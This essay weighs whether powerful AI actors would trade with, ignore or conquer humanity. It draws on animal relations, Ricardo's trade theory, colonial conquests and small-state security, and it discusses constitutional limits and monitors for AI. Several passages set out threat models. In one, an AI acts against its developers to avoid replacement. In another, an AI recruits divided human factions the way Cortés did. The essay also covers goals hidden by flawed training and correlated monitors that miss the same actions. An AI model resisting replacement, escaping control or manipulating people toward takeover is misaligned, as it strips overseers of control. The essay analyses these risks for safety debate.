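In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which they could easily kill. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught a rodent in 67 per cent of attempts among the monkeys and in 25 per cent elsewhere. A wolf that ate a young gelada would presumably have to hunt without the herd again.

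Optimists about AI think most relations between powerful agents with different goals end in mutual benefit, avoidance, or the stronger side ignoring the weaker. People and pollinating bees benefit each other, swimmers avoid jellyfish because a fight would not be worth it, and people ignore most plankton. On this view, an AI actor that needed energy might find a new source rather than fight for ours, and one that wanted rare orchids might pay people to look for them. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in 2023 that people would trade with ants if the two could talk, as people and AI systems can, because ants could clean pipes and inspect narrow spaces.

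The optimists accept that an AI actor might destroy humanity, deliberately or as a side effect. But they think disaster is a small share of what happens between unequal parties, and they see no reason for that share to grow as the stronger party becomes more capable. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy others, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them.

Counts of relations between species are skewed because they mostly include species that still exist. People hunted all nine species of moa, large flightless birds in New Zealand, to extinction within roughly two centuries of arriving there. The moa are as easy to overlook as the Balinese kingdoms, which are missing from older lists of states.

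Greater ability has also made human indifference more dangerous. People with bulldozers may care as little about forest beetles as people with stone axes did, but they clear far more forest. Bengio and colleagues point out that human activity is causing a mass extinction that nobody intends. An AI actor that ignored people would be harmless only while its projects stayed small or away from them.

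Being useful to a stronger species does not guarantee a good life. The world has more than 25 billion chickens, and most of those raised for meat live for a few weeks. Honeybees have beekeepers, but the rusty patched bumblebee, which nobody keeps, joined the US endangered species list in 2017. The optimists offer domestication as an example of a tolerable outcome and suggest that pampered house cats have done well out of it, but those cats have survived with most of their autonomy gone, which many people would count as a catastrophe if it happened to them.

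### Trading and taking

Economists have a more precise reason for hope in the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI actor can write 100 pages of software or grow 10 baskets of food, while a person can write one page or grow one basket. The AI actor gives up ten pages of software for each basket it grows, while the person gives up only one. If the person trades baskets to the AI actor for five pages each, both gain.

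The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the best recent argument from trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and an AI with different goals each have reason to disable the other first, much like people in Hobbes's state of nature. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Each side could then gain from many small deals and would lose those gains by attacking.

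Ricardo's principle compares trading with not trading, and assumes that each side keeps what it owns. A strong enough actor can also compare trading with taking. If a person's work is worth 10 a year to an AI actor, but the sunlight and minerals of the land they live on would yield 50 a year if nobody lived there, the AI actor could gain more by taking the land than by trading.

| Arrangement | Person receives each year | AI actor gains each year |
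|---|---|---|
| The person stays and sells the work for 6 | 6 | 4 |
| The person moves away and lets the land for 30 | 30 | 20 |
| The AI actor takes the land | 0 | 50 |

Both sides prefer the lease to the present arrangement, so a peaceful bargain exists, and a person whose title was secure would benefit greatly from a rich neighbour. But the AI actor gains most by taking the land, unless seizure would lose it at least 30 a year. Losing the person's work would not be enough to deter it, because even if the person worked for nothing, that work would be worth only 10 to the AI actor. Under the restraint condition with *d* = 0.9, the AI actor would then hold back only if seizure also brought an immediate loss of at least 350. At *d* = 0.99, that loss would have to be at least 3,950.

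Something similar happened to American horses, which tractors displaced without physical force. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Comparative advantage still applied to horses, but their work was no longer worth the feed and pasture they used. People, unlike horses, can own land and shares, so their prospects depend much more on whether others respect their property than on what their work is worth.

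Optimists can reply that an AI actor might become so rich that it would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. An actor able to collect all the Sun's light, for example, would give up less than one part in two billion by leaving us the light that reaches the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, answered in a 2024 essay that being able to spare something does not make an actor willing to give it. He applied the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and got about 77 dollars, which Arnault does not give to everyone who asks.

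Yudkowsky is right that wealth does not create goodwill, but it does reduce how much goodwill is necessary. An AI actor with even a faint preference for human survival might spare us once it could draw on the Sun's output. The danger would be greater before that, when most of what it could reach was still mines, power stations and factories on Earth.

### Deals that last until one side can win

Bengio and colleagues accept that people and a self-preserving AI might strike a mutually beneficial deal while the AI was too weak to overpower them, but they expect the deal to hold only until the AI was strong enough to do so. This is the commitment problem again, with humanity as the declining side. Salib and Goldstein's contracts are most useful while an AI could do serious damage but could not expect to win. The contracts might also shorten that period, because an AI with property could buy computers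 and hire people.

An AI can be the declining side too. Bengio and colleagues note that if an AI learns its developers are about to replace it with a new version, it may act against them even with little chance of success. Suppose it values reaching its goal at 100 and gives itself a 5 per cent chance of escaping. Trying is worth 5 to it, and waiting for replacement is worth nothing. Promising it something it valued at more than 5 would be enough to stop it from trying, but only if it believed the promise, and at present it could not sue anyone for breaking it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is strongest here, because it would give a weak AI a reason to trust people.

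### What conquerors needed from the conquered

Bengio and colleagues write that strong imbalances between human groups "have generally turned out badly for the underdog". That claim fits the peoples Europeans colonised much better than it fits the small states of the past eighty years. In several of the colonial cases, a small group with better technology and organisation took over a large society, as a small number of AI systems might.

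In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in front of his own army. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and smallpox had probably already killed many of his people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and defeated the Aztecs with the help of tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. Both conquerors used existing divisions. An AI actor could do the same, and could begin without an army of robots, by paying or persuading some people to act against others.

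These conquests are famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and weapons similar to Pizarro's, and only four reached Mexico. We therefore cannot infer from Pizarro's example how likely a small, better-equipped group is to win, though it is better evidence that large numbers do not make a divided society safe.

Tlaxcala is a more encouraging case. The Spanish crown let it keep its native government and excused it from some burdens, and in 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families went north to settle the frontier on favourable terms. Epidemics still killed most of its people. Spain honoured much of the bargain for a long time, and it continued to need loyal soldiers and settlers.

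Australia's cattle country shows what can happen when that need ends. British settlers in the south-east mainly wanted grass for sheep, and they drove Aboriginal people off it. On the northern cattle stations, owners depended on Aboriginal stockmen, whose families could stay on their ancestral land in return for work at little or no pay. From December 1968 the stations had to pay them the same wages as white workers, just as helicopters, fences and trucks were replacing much of their work. Many families then had to leave. Historians disagree about how much the wages or the machines caused this. Either way, the stockmen's usefulness had protected their place on the land better than any right to it.

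### How far people resemble small states

The comparison between people and small states has six main parts, and people could change some of them by how they build AI.

| What protects small states | The position of people facing AI actors | Whether design could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers want something from them | AI systems still need people to make chips and run power stations, but better robots could end this | Yes, if people keep some of this work, probably at a cost |
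| A rival great power may defend them | Another AI actor might, if it would lose from our defeat | Partly, by keeping several independent systems |
| Other governments share a rule against conquest | AI systems learn human norms in training, but may not keep to them | Yes, and developers can test for it |
| Great powers' aims usually change slowly | Retraining or a new version can change an AI's aims within weeks | Yes, for better or worse |
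| Gaps in power usually open over decades | AI can copy itself onto as many computers as it can get | Partly, through limits on computing power |
| A defeated state can come back | People might not regain control, and extinction is final | Only through preparation beforehand |

Rivalry between AI actors is the least certain of these protections. European empires competed fiercely in Africa, but in Berlin in 1885 they still agreed on rules for claiming its coasts, without inviting any African rulers. AI actors might similarly respect each other's property because they could hurt each other, but treat human property as unclaimed. Copies of the same AI system might not compete with each other at all.

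Governments support the norm against conquest partly because it protects their own borders. An AI actor would get no such benefit from respecting our borders unless it feared what others would do to it. Carayannis and Draper (2022) argue in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* that a superintelligence emerging while war is still normal would be a catastrophic danger, whether a state used it to seek domination or it went to war for itself. A peace treaty would directly address the danger from states. It would help with the danger from the AI itself only if AI systems took on the norm from the people who trained them, which is possible but unproven.

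People have one advantage over small states because they train AI systems, test them before release and can partly examine their internal workings. Denmark had no part in forming the aims of the United States. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that training can go wrong without anyone noticing, because a system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in every test but the wrong behaviour in new circumstances. Better methods might solve this, and no law of international politics rules that out, so the history of conquest should not automatically lead to pessimism.

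An AI workforce could grow much faster than any state has. If AI systems did one millionth of the world's work and their capacity doubled every month, they would match all human workers in about twenty months. Chip factories take years to build, so growth this fast is unlikely to last, but even a short burst could outpace negotiations. Limits on computing power would leave more time to negotiate.

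The last protection, recovery after defeat, is the hardest to replace. Kuwait regained independence after seven months and the Baltic states after about fifty years, because their people were still there and other countries had survived. Humanity has no outside allies who could restore it, so in this respect it is closer to one of Hobbes's individuals than to a state.

### Bounding a stronger AI by constitutional means

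In Bull's reading of Hobbes, mankind has lacked an outside enemy, and a hostile AI actor would be one. A strict Hobbesian might then ask everyone to unite under a single ruler. That ruler would need very powerful AI to be of any use against it, and nobody could restrain the ruler afterwards.

Deudney's system of mutual restraints offers another way to unite. Devanshu Singh, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, has co-authored work on republican constitutionalism and the problem of controlling superintelligence. Republican constitutionalism is a tradition of divided and limited power, and Deudney's *Bounding Power* also draws on it. To apply that tradition to AI, people would have to prevent any one system from gaining the means to act alone. For example, a system that designed chips would not also run the factories that made them, and no system would control its own power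 supply or train its successor. People would hold the authority to start and stop each system.

Bengio and colleagues propose several limits that fit this plan. Developers could restrict an AI to a narrow field, limit the actions open to it, or let it plan only a short way ahead. They also propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could estimate the risk that another AI's action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

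Multiple checks help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action one time in a thousand. If they are copies of the same system, they make the same mistakes and all miss it one time in ten. A market with many developers would help, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues for a pluralist structure on political grounds. It also accepts that nobody should give unverified strangers AI that could help make a pathogen, so plurality would need limits.

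These limits would also make AI less useful. A company whose system could plan only a day ahead would be at a disadvantage against one whose system could plan a year ahead, and Bengio and colleagues think only worldwide coordination can remove this competitive pressure. They add that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it.

A harder problem is that a constitution needs people who can tell when someone has broken it. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are mentally comparable. Rost applies six tests to a superintelligence with limited authority, including whether people can correct it and whether it can dominate them, and finds that it fails four, though better institutions might fix two of these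 failures. In 1800 a state legislator in Virginia could see a federal army coming and understand what it was for. People overseeing a much more capable AI might have to ask another AI what it was doing, and they would need good reason to trust that second AI before relying on its answer.
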